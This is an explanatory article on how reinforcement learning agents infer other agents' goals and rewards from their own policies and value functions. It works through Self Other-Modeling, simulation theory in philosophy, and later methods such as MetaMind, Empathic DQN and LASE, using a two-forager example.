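# Inferring other agents' goals from one's own in multi-agent reinforcement learning

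## What does it mean to infer another agent's goal from one's own?

Goal inference is the task of working out what another agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, share an environment, and each learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Each agent is told what earns it reward, but often not what earns the others theirs. In one family of methods, an agent that has learned how to act on each of several goals infers another agent's goal by looking for the one under which it would have made the same moves itself. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea as a question: "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?"

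Inferring another agent's goal from one's own is useful only if the two agents are similar in the right way. Much of the difficulty is in defining that similarity, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it.

### Two foragers

Ana and Ben gather food in the same patch of forest and put it in one basket. The patch holds berries, nuts and mushrooms. Each morning chance gives each of them, separately, a taste for one of the three. Ana knows her own taste and Ben knows his, but neither can see the other's, and they do not talk. At nightfall both receive the same score: one point for every item in the basket that at least one of them likes, minus one point for every item that neither likes. (This is a simplified relative of a game that Raileanu and colleagues built, in which two agents collect coloured coins on a grid.)

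The forest is a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in one environment. A Markov game has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. Here a state records where the foragers stand and what food is left, and the next state depends on what both foragers do. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on how the foragers got there (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the model to Shapley's "stochastic games" of 1953 and the name "Markov game" to Littman in 1994.

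A forager's policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each situation. Her reward function assigns numbers to events, in this case by scoring the basket. Her goal is the hidden variable that determines what earns reward that day, which here is her taste. The goal set contains every goal she thinks another forager might have, namely berries, nuts and mushrooms.

The value V of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, and the value Q of an action in a state is the total it can expect if it takes that action first. Most work multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number just below one, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes V and Q with a subscript for the agent, because each agent has its own.

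Ana cannot compute either quantity from her own policy alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that, in general, each agent's value function depends on the joint policy, which is the product of all the agents' individual policies. In the forest, Ben's goal matters to Ana because it shapes what he will do next and because the score depends on it directly.

Suppose that Ana likes berries today and a nut lies at her feet. Picking it up earns a point if Ben likes nuts and loses a point if he likes berries or mushrooms. If she knows nothing about his taste, each of the three is equally likely, so picking up the nut is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average and she should leave it. If she knew his taste, she would pick up the nut only on the days when he likes nuts, for an average of +1/3. She would want to know his taste even if they had separate baskets and no common interest, because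 if Ben likes berries, he will strip the bushes she was saving for the afternoon.

Ana can't see Ben's goal, but she sees him walk past a berry bush towards the nut trees. Suppose she would take that path eight times in ten if she wanted nuts, and once in ten if she wanted either of the other two foods. If Ben acts as she would, the probability that he wants nuts rises from 1/3 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. The nut at her feet is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should pick it up.

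*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. Ana's model of Ben is a self-model, because she uses her own policy to make predictions about him. She could instead have used fictitious play, a method from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone describe, in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and expects the same frequencies in future. Counting doesn't require the players to be similar, but it takes many observations and gives Ana little to go on when Ben is somewhere she has never seen him before.

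Ana's problem is a case of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, which requires an assumption about how the agent chose that behaviour, usually that the choice was close to optimal. Even then, more than one reward function fits. Ben's walk fits a taste for nuts, but it also fits a dislike of berries or a fondness for the view from the nut trees. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits too, since it makes every path equally good. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) describe this ambiguity as a key challenge for the field and argue that an agent can reduce it by interpreting the other's rewards through its own value function. Ana's list of three tastes reduces it more crudely.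 Much of the appeal of starting from oneself is that it easily rules out most of the explanations that behaviour alone allows, though it may also rule out the correct one.

### Three versions of the analogy assumption

The analogy assumption is that another agent's goals, or its way of pursuing them, are similar enough to one's own that one's own can serve as a model. Versions of the assumption differ in what the two agents are assumed to share.

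Ana's calculation relied on a shared goal set. It assumed that Ben's taste is one of the three she might have had, and that he pursues it as she would if it were hers. In symbols, π_Ben(a | s, g) = π_Ana(a | s, g) for every goal g on the list, where π(a | s, g) is the probability that a forager with goal g takes action a in state s. Their current goals can still differ. Ana is after berries, and she concludes that Ben is probably after nuts. Self Other-Modeling, the algorithm of Raileanu and colleagues, relies on the same assumption and begins every episode with equal weight on each goal that the other agent might have.

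A shared goal set is still a strong assumption, and it can fail in two ways. Ben may want something that is not on the list, such as truffles. Or he may want nuts but look for them differently, because he walks more slowly, plans badly or dislikes the dark end of the wood. In the second case, Ana may infer the wrong goal even though the right one is on her list.

A stronger version of the assumption is that Ben has the same reward function as Ana, so if berries score for her today, they also score for him. Ana then has nothing to learn about his tastes, but she can still estimate how well he is doing by imagining herself in his position and applying her own value function. Senadeera and colleagues describe earlier work by Bussmann and co-workers that imposes the learner's own value function on the other agent in this way, and they object that it assumes the other agent shares the learner's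 values. In the forest, Ana's and Ben's tastes are drawn independently at random, so the assumption is false on two days out of three. When Ana is after berries on one of those days and sees Ben pass the bush, she has to treat his walk as a blunder or as a detour to better bushes. She never considers that he might prefer nuts. Psychologists call this kind of error projection, which means attributing one's own goals to someone else beyond what the evidence about that person supports.

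The remaining version still uses one's own rewards but doesn't require the other agent's to be the same. Ben's wants correspond to Ana's under some mapping, so that R_Ben(s, a) = R_Ana(φ(s), a), where R is a reward function and φ replaces some features of the state s with others. In an example from Senadeera and colleagues, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice understands another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining chocolate in its place. Their system, EMOTE, learns φ from the other agent's behaviour. With the right φ, Ana would conclude that Ben values nuts as she values berries. She would then know that he wants nuts, and roughly how much, even if she has never wanted them herself.

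The mapping φ adds another unknown. If φ can change the scene in any way, some φ will fit almost any behaviour, and the claim that what Ben wants "corresponds" to what Ana wants has no content. The claim is informative only to the extent that φ is simple or stays the same from one scene to the next.

A shared reward function is the special case of correspondence in which φ changes nothing. The shared goal set is a different kind of assumption, because it concerns how an agent behaves given a goal, not which goal the agent has. Evidence for one version therefore need not support another. For example, an experiment showing that two agents take the same routes to coins provides little evidence about whether they like the same coins.

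### Older forms of the idea

In 1865, John Stuart Mill used an analogy of this kind to answer the more basic question of how anyone knows that other people have minds. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out, starts from two similarities. Other people have bodies like his, and he knows from his own case that such a body is a precondition of feelings. They also behave in ways that he knows feelings cause in him. He concludes that they have feelings too.

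The argument lost favour in the twentieth century. Critics objected that it generalises from a single case, and that nobody can check its conclusion, because nobody can have another person's experience without its becoming their own. Norman Malcolm went further and denied that people learn what thoughts and feelings are from their own case. A. J. Ayer replied to the single-case objection that one life contains countless instances of a mental state occurring with its typical behaviour. Alec Hyslop thought that one case was enough, given the principle that like causes have like effects. If Mill's bodily states cause his feelings, similar bodily states should cause similar feelings in others.

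Only some of these objections apply to Ana. She assumes that Ben has a goal and asks which one it is. Her answer can also be checked, since the score at nightfall gives some information about Ben's goal, and if Ben were a program, his designer could look it up. But Ayer's reply does not remove the worry about generalizing from a single case. However many walks Ana has taken, all of them were her own, so they cannot show her how much foragers vary.

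In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working separately, moved the idea from justification to psychology. Their simulation theory, which Alvin Goldman later developed, describes how people in fact understand each other. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She needs no general knowledge of how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision-making. Raileanu and colleagues cite Gordon's 1986 paper as one of their inspirations, but the theory also has a more direct link to reinforcement learning. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, quotes a 2009 paper by the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, which says that on a simulation account people infer goals by inverting their own planning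 process, "the planning mechanism used in model-based reinforcement learning".

Gordon and Goldman disagree about how much inference this takes. In Goldman's version, the simulator goes through the simulated state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then judges that the other person is in it. Gordon thinks this repeats Mill's argument and is needlessly elaborate. On his account, the brain starts with the same inputs for self and other, including preferences, and spends effort only on correcting them when a prediction fails. He suggests that this suited small groups whose members mostly found the same things attractive or threatening, but needs far more correction between distant cultures.

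That default is closer to a shared reward function than to a shared goal set. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry whose current version Gordon co-wrote, describes simulators as making no adjustments at first and attributing their own current states to the other person. Setting those states aside takes effort, so the theory predicts that people will often wrongly attribute their own states to others. Self Other-Modeling draws on Gordon but does not initially favour the agent's own goal when inferring another's.

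The main rival to simulation theory, called the theory-theory, holds that people understand each other by applying mostly tacit principles about how beliefs, desires and actions are related. One such principle would be that people tend to take actions they believe will bring about what they want. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, whose version is covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), hold that children build the theory much as scientists do, by gathering evidence and revising hypotheses that fail. Other theorists think that much of it is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols explain the contrast between simulation and theory with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how it will behave in certain weather can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and fly it. Simulation resembles the second method,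 except that people don't have to build the model because they use their own minds.

Daniel Dennett doubted that the two views differ. He argued that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about bridges, and that imagining being another person should be no different. Heal and Goldman agreed that simulating something radically unlike oneself takes a theory, but replied that a system relevantly similar to its target need only run its own processes and observe the result. Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then at least believe that it is similar to the target, and that this belief is already a small theory. One reply is that the similarity must exist, but the simulator need not know about it.

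The reply describes Self Other-Modeling rather well. The designer uses a copy of the agent's own network as the model of the other agent, and the predictions are good if the two agents happen to be similar. Nothing in the algorithm states this similarity or represents the possibility that it is absent.

Many philosophers now think that people do some of both. Heal, for example, restricts simulation to thinking that follows reasons. If a friend wants sushi and knows a restaurant that takes orders by telephone, imagining the same desire and knowledge is enough to predict that the friend will call the restaurant. But if the friend has taken an unfamiliar drug, one has to know what the drug does to predict their state of mind.

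## How can an agent infer a goal by running its own policy?

To estimate whether Ben wanted nuts, Ana had to know how often she would take his path if she wanted nuts herself. A learning agent can get such frequencies by running its own policy from the other agent's position, with a different goal as input. Self Other-Modeling (SOM), which Raileanu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, does this with a single neural network. Later work on self-models often cites SOM as the origin of the approach.

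### One network, two positions

Each SOM agent has a network f with three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal, and its current estimate of the other agent's goal. The network has two outputs, a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come:

(π, V) = f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other; θ)

Here z_self is the agent's goal, z̃_other is its estimate of the other agent's goal, and θ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The state s_self records where everything is on the grid and which of the two agents moves next.

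Ana runs f in this form to choose her own moves. To interpret Ben's moves she runs it again with the same weights, but she marks Ben as the one who is about to move and swaps the two goals:

π̃_other = f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self; θ)

Ana gives her policy her guess about Ben's taste in place of her own. The policy then outputs what she would do in his position if she wanted what she thinks he wants, and she uses this as her prediction of Ben's next move.

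Suppose Ben then makes a move to which this prediction gave a low probability. Ana changes her guess about his taste, which is the goal input to her network, and keeps everything else fixed, including the network's weights. The loss is −log π̃_other(a), where a is Ben's move, and it is small when the prediction gave that move a high probability. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how a network's loss depends on each of its weights, can also find how the loss depends on an input. Ana uses it to shift her guess a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* (2025) summarizes this method as inferring goals by maximum likelihood and stresses that the agent needs no separate model of others.

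A training episode goes like this:

1. Each agent starts with equal weight on every goal in the goal set.
2. The agent whose turn it is takes the top-ranked goal in its estimate, treats it as the other's goal, and draws an action from its policy.
3. The other agent sees the action and runs its own network from the first agent's position, usually ten times, adjusting its goal estimate after each run.
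4. The agents take turns until the episode ends.
5. Each agent updates its weights with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the agent's value estimate predicted.

The goal estimate therefore changes several times per move and resets each episode, whereas the weights change only between episodes. Only reward trains the weights, so no part of the training pushes Ana's network to predict Ben accurately. Ben has his own weights, so Ana's network becomes a good model of him only to the extent that training on the same game leads them both to play alike.

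Gradient steps need something that can change by a small amount, and a goal such as "nuts" can't. The network receives a goal as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen goal and a 0 for each of the others. Ana gets round the problem by keeping a score z_g for each goal g and converting the scores with a device called Gumbel-Softmax. Before each inference run she adds a random number n_g to each score, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and computes

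y_g = exp((z_g + n_g)/τ) / Σ_h exp((z_h + n_h)/τ)

If the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight goes to the goal with the highest noisy score, so y is close to a choice of one goal. But y still changes smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can compute a gradient. The noise makes Ana try different goals, and each goal g gets the highest noisy score with a probability proportional to exp(z_g). The gradient is somewhat biased, because the network receives a blend of goals when the real goal is a single one.

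When Ana chooses her own move, she feeds in only the top-ranked goal, as if it were certain, rather than a blend. This loses information. Suppose she wants berries, and her estimate of Ben's goal puts 0.4 on nuts and 0.3 on each of the other foods. Picking up the nut at her feet is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but her policy gets the same input as if she were sure that Ben wants nuts. Training can partly make up for this. The network remembers the episode so far and learns from the rewards that such guesses bring, so it can learn to rely less on early ones.

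### The other agent is assumed to know one's goal

When Ana predicts Ben's move, she uses her own true goal as the input for "the other's goal," so she models Ben as already knowing what she wants. The real Ben doesn't know this when the episode starts and has to work from a guess, just as she does with his goal.

This can mislead her. Suppose Ana wants berries and Ben wants nuts, but Ben wrongly thinks Ana wants mushrooms and picks one up for her. Ana assumes Ben knows she wants berries, so she can explain his choice only by concluding that he wants mushrooms himself. Errors like this should be most common in the opening moves, when both agents' guesses are poor and a correct inference would be most useful.

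Ana could instead feed in an estimate of what Ben thinks she wants. But Ben's behaviour also depends on what he thinks she thinks he wants, and so on without end. SOM stops this regress at the earliest possible point. This is a reasonable simplification, though Raileanu and colleagues do not report how much it reduces accuracy.

### Scoring every goal exactly

With only three goals, Ana could do without gradients. Suppose Ben makes two moves, and her own policy, run from his position, gives each of them a probability of 0.7 if the goal is nuts, 0.2 if it is mushrooms and 0.1 if it is berries. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probabilities of the observed moves, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

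P(g | a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g)

The three priors are equal, so they cancel. Nuts scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, mushrooms 0.04 and berries 0.01, which add up to 0.54. The posterior probability of nuts is 0.49/0.54, or about 0.91, up from 0.70 after the first move.

The gradient method also ranks nuts first, but with different weights. The rough comparison here ignores the Gumbel noise and assumes that the network's prediction for a mix of goals is the average of its predictions for each goal, weighted the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten updates per move, the usual settings in the 2018 experiments, the weight on nuts then rises from 0.33 to about 0.46 after the first move and 0.58 after the second.

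The weights depend on the settings, so Ana should not treat them as probabilities. If she kept updating on the first move alone, the weight on nuts would approach 1, although a single move justifies only 0.70. The gradient method searches for the goal that makes the latest move most likely, and repeating the update counts the same evidence again. Earlier moves affect the result through the scores they produced and through the network's memory. This makes little difference if Ana acts only on the top-ranked goal and the evidence keeps favouring the same goal. It could matter if Ben took six steps towards the nut trees and then one towards the mushrooms, because the settings would then determine how easily the last step outweighs the others.

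Exact scoring also takes little compute when there are few goals. It takes one run of the network per goal for each move, so three runs in the forest, whereas the gradient method takes ten runs forwards and ten backwards. A network with memory would have to keep a separate memory for each goal. The gradient method becomes more useful when there are too many goals to list, or when they vary continuously.

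An observer can sometimes rank hypotheses by exact scores even when there are millions of them. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) do this in a block-stacking puzzle where the observer has to work out which agents form a team and what each team is building. There are 7,154,784 possible answers at every step. One policy network, trained in advance, takes a candidate team and goal as input, and a hypothesis's score is the sum of the log probabilities the network gives to the observed moves. With equal priors, this produces the same ranking as Bayes' rule.

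The calculation is feasible because each team's score doesn't depend on the other teams' goals. The scores add up, and the search can discard a way of dividing the agents into teams if even its best total is too low. At the last step, the search assembled only ten complete hypotheses, and it returned the same ranking as an exhaustive search in less than half the running time.

Thomas and colleagues also set a minimum for the probabilities. Without one, a single move by Ben that Ana's policy would never make in pursuit of nuts would permanently rule out nuts as the goal. Any self-model needs a similar allowance if the other agent may sometimes act in ways that the model's owner would not. Unlike a SOM agent, however, their observer only watches, so it doesn't have to act on its conclusions while it is still forming them.

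### The Coin, Recipe and Door games

Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three two-agent grid games, in which both agents see the whole grid but neither sees the other's goal. They compared SOM with an "informed" agent, which received the other's true goal as an input and so showed how much an agent could gain from perfect inference. They also compared it with three uninformed agents. The first had no model of the other agent. The second, the "integrated predictor", had an extra output on its policy network that learned to predict the other's next action. The third, the "separate predictor", was adapted from a 2016 method by He He and co-workers. It made the same prediction with a second network and passed that network's internal state to the policy.

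Ana and Ben's forest is based on the Coin game. An 8 × 8 grid holds four coins in each of three colours, and each agent draws a colour as its goal. The agents take ten turns each, and both receive the same reward at the end. The reward depends on how many coins the two agents collected in total in each colour. It is the sum of the squared counts for the two goal colours, minus the squared count for the third colour. Eight coins divided equally between the two goal colours earn 4² + 4² = 32. An agent that can't tell its partner's colour from the third colour may collect coins of both. If the pair ends up with four coins in one goal colour, two in the other and two in the third colour, the reward falls to 4² + 2² − 2² = 16.

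SOM agents earned more than all the uninformed agents and less than the informed ones because of which coins they collected. Informed agents collected as many coins of their partner's colour as of their own. SOM agents collected fewer of their partner's colour than of their own, but clearly more of it than of the useless colour. The uninformed agents collected the partner's colour and the useless colour equally often. Even the two predictors did this, although they guessed the partner's next action correctly about half the time in a game with five possible actions. They never learned to use these predictions to work out which coins were worth collecting.

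I would be wrong, though, to credit the whole advantage to the self-model.

SOM differs from the predictors in two ways. It explicitly represents the other agent's goal, with a list of possible goals, and it infers that goal by running its own policy. Testing an agent that represented the goal in the same way but inferred it with a separately learned model would show which difference matters, but the 2018 experiments include no such agent. The explicit representation may well be useful by itself, since Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, found that a separately trained estimate of an opponent's destination made learning more stable in competitive foraging games.

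In the Recipe game, the agents compete. Each has to collect three items, and the grid holds only two of each kind. The four recipes are two suns and a star, two stars and a moon, two moons and a lightning bolt, and two lightning bolts and a sun. An agent receives the name of its recipe and has to learn the ingredients. The two agents' recipes always overlap, so only one of them can finish. An agent earns 1 point for completing its recipe and loses 0.1 for each unnecessary item it collects.

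An agent that needs two suns and a star should play differently against different opponents. If the opponent needs two lightning bolts and a sun, the agent should take both suns quickly, because it cannot reach its goal if it loses either one. If the opponent needs two stars and a moon, the agent can stop it by taking one star early.

All the agents first practised on a version without overlapping recipes, where they completed their recipes about 90% of the time. SOM then won about 75–80% of its games against the uninformed agents, which won about 15–20%. The separate predictor did no better than even against the agent with no model. But the informed agent beat SOM by a large margin, so SOM's inferences were still too late or too unreliable to give it much of the benefit of knowing the other agent's goal.

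These matches are also a small test of how similar the agents must be for SOM to work. SOM's opponents here did not run SOM, and the agent with no model never tried to infer SOM's goal, although SOM's calculation assumed this agent already knew it. SOM still won, but the mismatch was mild because all the agents had learned the same recipes in the same grid, and SOM had started from the trained network of the agent with no model.

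In the Door game, the two agents must take different roles. Five doors line the left wall of a 5 × 9 grid, with a goal square behind each, and five switches line the right wall. A door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. Both agents earn 3 points if either reaches its own goal, and they lose 0.1 for every step. One agent must therefore give up its own goal, work out which door its partner is heading for, and go to the matching switch. The game draws its players from a pool of five agents with separate policies and hides their identities so that no agent can recognise a partner and settle into a fixed role.

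SOM again did better on average than the uninformed agents, but its lead over the two predictors was smaller. A self-model is less useful here until the agent has learned both roles, because an agent that has only walked to its own door has no experience to explain why another agent is walking to a switch.

Across the three games, SOM agents identified the other agent's goal in about 60–80% of episodes. An inference counted only if the estimate stayed correct until the end of the game. Blind guessing would succeed one time in five in the Door game. In the Coin and Recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences had settled within the first five steps, or in roughly three of every five episodes overall. Inferences took longer in the Door game, which Raileanu and colleagues give as part of the reason for SOM's narrower lead there.

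Increasing the number of updates per move from one to five improved SOM's performance in the Coin game by 6.9%, but increasing it from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. Backpropagating through the network at every step made SOM slower to train than the other agents.

In all three games, the agents drew their goals from one set, had the same actions available and learned in the same environment. The results therefore show that a self-model can work when the analogy assumption is close to true by design, but they give little evidence of how quickly the model gets worse as the agents become less alike. Raileanu and colleagues left to future work the cases where agents have different actions, reward functions, roles or strategies, or meet new partners after training.

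### Self-models since 2018

Unfamiliar partners are the subject of Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their agent plays a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A large language model chooses the agent's next skill, meaning a subtask such as chopping or washing up, and a simpler controller carries out the individual moves. The agent wants to know which skill its partner is using. Exact inference would require the partner's controller, which it doesn't have, so it uses its own:

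π_partner(a | o, ψ) ≈ π_self(a | τ, ψ)

Here ψ is a candidate skill, o is what the partner sees, and τ is what the agent itself has seen. The agent multiplies these probabilities over a short window of recent moves, as Ana did with Ben's two steps. It sets its prior by counting how often the partner seems to have completed each skill so far and adding one to each count. If the partner has washed up five times, the agent starts the next window treating washing up as likely, but a few moves towards the chopping board can change that.

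The twelve partners were new to the agent, and their training had given them different preferences among the subtasks. The agent identified the partner's skill correctly 79%, 71% and 61% of the time in three kitchen layouts. This test was harder than the 2018 games, and the self-model did reasonably well. But it was only about as accurate as ProAgent, a language-model agent without the Bayesian calculation, which scored 78%, 71% and 60%.

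The improvement was in how the agent used its inferences. It dropped its current skill when the partner's moves became too improbable under its estimate. In the most open kitchen, even after identifying the partner's skill correctly, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. Still, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher in most of the kitchens, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the language model's weak planning.

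The approximation in that formula is the shared-goal-set version of the analogy assumption. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) makes the same assumption explicit in its design by using one policy to choose goals and another to pursue them. It assumes that the best way to pursue a goal is the same for every agent, while the best choice of goal depends on the agent and its teammate. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) assumes less. Its agent models the other using the same structure as its own model, but infers the other's preferences and habits during play instead of copying its own.

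*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the self-model but drops the search at each step. An agent knows its own goals and remembers its own actions, so its history provides examples of which goals lead to which actions. MetaMind trains a network on these examples to infer goals from actions. It checks each inferred goal by feeding it back into the policy and comparing the resulting actions with the ones the agent took. It then applies the same network to other agents' actions.

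Wang and colleagues also prove that this kind of inference can tolerate limited differences between the agents. For each candidate goal, the observer lists the gaps between the actions its own model predicts and the actions it sees. Let γ be the smallest distance between the list for the true goal and the list for any other candidate. Let δ be an upper bound on the prediction error under the true goal caused by differences in the two agents' policies, beliefs and models of the world. If δ is less than γ/2, the candidate with the smallest total gap is the true goal, because the true goal's total gap is at most δ and every other candidate's is at least γ − δ, which is larger than δ.

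So a self-model can be inexact, as long as its error is less than half the difference that a change of goal would make to the predicted behavior. If Ben walks to the nut trees a little more slowly than Ana would, she can still tell whether he wants nuts or berries when the two lie in opposite directions, but perhaps not when they grow side by side.

A companion theorem gives a length of observation that is enough for a given δ, and this length increases with δ. But δ accumulates over the observed moves. If the other agent differs from the observer by the same amount at every move, the formula implies that the guarantee applies only when that amount is below a fixed limit, no matter how long the observer watches.

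MetaMind's experiments used battles from the video game StarCraft, in which a team of agents fights a computer-controlled enemy. In the most relevant experiment, the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. After a little more tuning, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7% over eight battles, against 25.9% for MARIE, a rival system whose agents pool information during training. This is encouraging evidence that self-models can cope with a teammate with different habits. It is weaker evidence that they can infer goals, because the replacement had learned by the same method to win the same kind of battle, and the win rate depends on planning as well as inference.

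The three systems from Thomas, Goel and Wang and their colleagues were not tested on the Coin, Recipe or Door game, so they extend the idea without replicating the 2018 figures. Like SOM, they rely on a list of candidates. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that SOM and its successors reduce the problem to picking the other agent's current task from a fixed library, which many environments do not supply. Goel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since they had to specify their agent's skills by hand.

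## Can an agent judge another's rewards with its own reward function?

Self Other-Modeling infers a goal that would explain another agent's actions. An agent can also skip that inference and use its own reward function to estimate what it would have earned from what happened to the other agent. If Ana sees Ben pick a berry, and berries score a point for her, she credits him with a point. Her estimate is the same whether he planned the trip well or wandered to the bush by accident.

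Ana's estimate is correct only if Ben shares her reward function. When she wants berries and he wants nuts, she will conclude from his pile of nuts that he has done badly.

### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, wanted to stop a robot from harming bystanders whom its designer had forgotten to mention in the reward function. Their algorithm, Empathic DQN, extends the Deep Q-Network, a method that trains a neural network to estimate Q. After each move, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the robot and the other agent have changed places, and the robot's own Q estimates what that state would be worth. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns to predict a mixture of the two agents' prospects:

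β · [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) · γ max Q(s′_swap, a′)

Here r is the robot's reward, s′ is the next state, s′_swap is the same state with the two agents' places swapped, and each maximum is over the next action a′. The selfishness parameter β sets the balance between the robot and the other agent. At β = 1 the robot is an ordinary Q-learner, and at β = 0 it considers only the other agent.

In one of the two experiments, a robot and a human share a room with nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1 point, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. Suppose the robot has three batteries, the human has none, and one is left. Taking it gives the robot 0.7, and leaving it gives the human a chance at 1. If we ignore discounting, the robot should leave the battery when 0.7β is less than 1 − β, that is, when β is below about 0.59. This assumes the human would fetch the battery as the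 robot would, although the human in the experiment moved at random. The division was most equal at β = 0.5. At 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

In the other experiment, a robot earns a point for every step it stays in working order, and a cat wanders around the same room. When they collide, their relative positions determine which one gets hurt. A hurt cat leaves the room, which benefits a selfish robot because the cat is the only danger. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, but they eventually learned to survive without hurting it.

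The update rule includes the effect of the robot's next move on the other agent, but it uses the robot's selfish Q to value everything after that move. If a rescue takes five steps, the robot gets almost no credit for the first four. This weakness doesn't show in these small rooms.

This may explain why Empathic DQN, in a later test, did well when a trapped person was close to the shortest route to a goal square and poorly when the rescue required a detour. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. It used grids based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child, and the agent earned points only for reaching the goal square quickly.

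Tong and colleagues also object that Empathic DQN assumes that both agents have similar tasks. Their own agent learns Q-values for many randomly generated reward functions and judges the other's position by averaging over them. This requires only that the world works the same way for both agents. Being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any purpose, so the agent can tell that it is bad without knowing what the trapped person wants. It rescued the person more than 99% of the time in all four layouts that contained one. However, the agent also added its estimate to the reward, which lets ordinary Q-learning pass credit back to the earlier steps of a detour. The experiment doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible for the result.

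Bussmann and colleagues point out several limits of their method. They programmed the swap by hand, and it used the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The robot also needs to know which of its rewards apply to which agents. A fall may be bad for most bodies, but a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat.

Empathic DQN estimates how the other agent is doing and gives the first agent a reason to care about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested these two parts separately. In their simplest game, one agent has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner. This agent rarely passed food when it could see that its partner was hungry but the partner's hunger did not affect its own need. It passed food regularly when half of the partner's need counted towards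 its own.

In another version, the agent could not see its partner's need, only an outward expression of it, like a facial expression. Because the agent knew its own need, it learned to infer needs from its own expressions, then applied this to its partner's. This helped it learn to share, but Yoshida and Man had given both agents the same fixed rule for turning needs into expressions.

### Paying for unexpected help

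Ana can also use her own rewards to judge what Ben's actions are worth to her. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, presented a method at NeurIPS, called LASE, in which agents give away part of their rewards on this basis. With two agents, the share that Ana gives Ben is

w = [Q(a, b) − Σ π̃(b′) Q(a, b′)] / [max Q(a, b′) − min Q(a, b′)]

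Q is Ana's own value function, a is her action, b is Ben's action, and b′ ranges over the actions he could have taken. π̃(b′) is the probability she assigned to each one. So the numerator measures how much better Ben's action was for her than she expected. If the result is negative, she gives nothing.

The perspective-taking happens in π̃, where one network turns Ana's view of the world into a guess at Ben's view, and a policy trained on Ana's rewards then predicts what she would do if she saw that. Ben's actual moves help train the first network, so its guesses can improve with experience. Ana never estimates what Ben earned.

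In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oddly, the formula gives a cooperating partner a smaller share of the reward the more likely they were expected to cooperate. If Ana expects Ben to cooperate with probability 0.9 and he does, she gives him 10% of her reward. If she had expected it with probability 0.2, she would give him 80%. Even so, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time.

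Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in Cleanup, where agents earn points by eating apples. The apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and an agent earns nothing for cleaning it. In the run they describe in detail, one of four agents did all the cleaning, and gifts from the other three made up much of the difference in points. When LASE played with three scripted agents, it gave the most to the one that always cleaned and the least to the one that never did.

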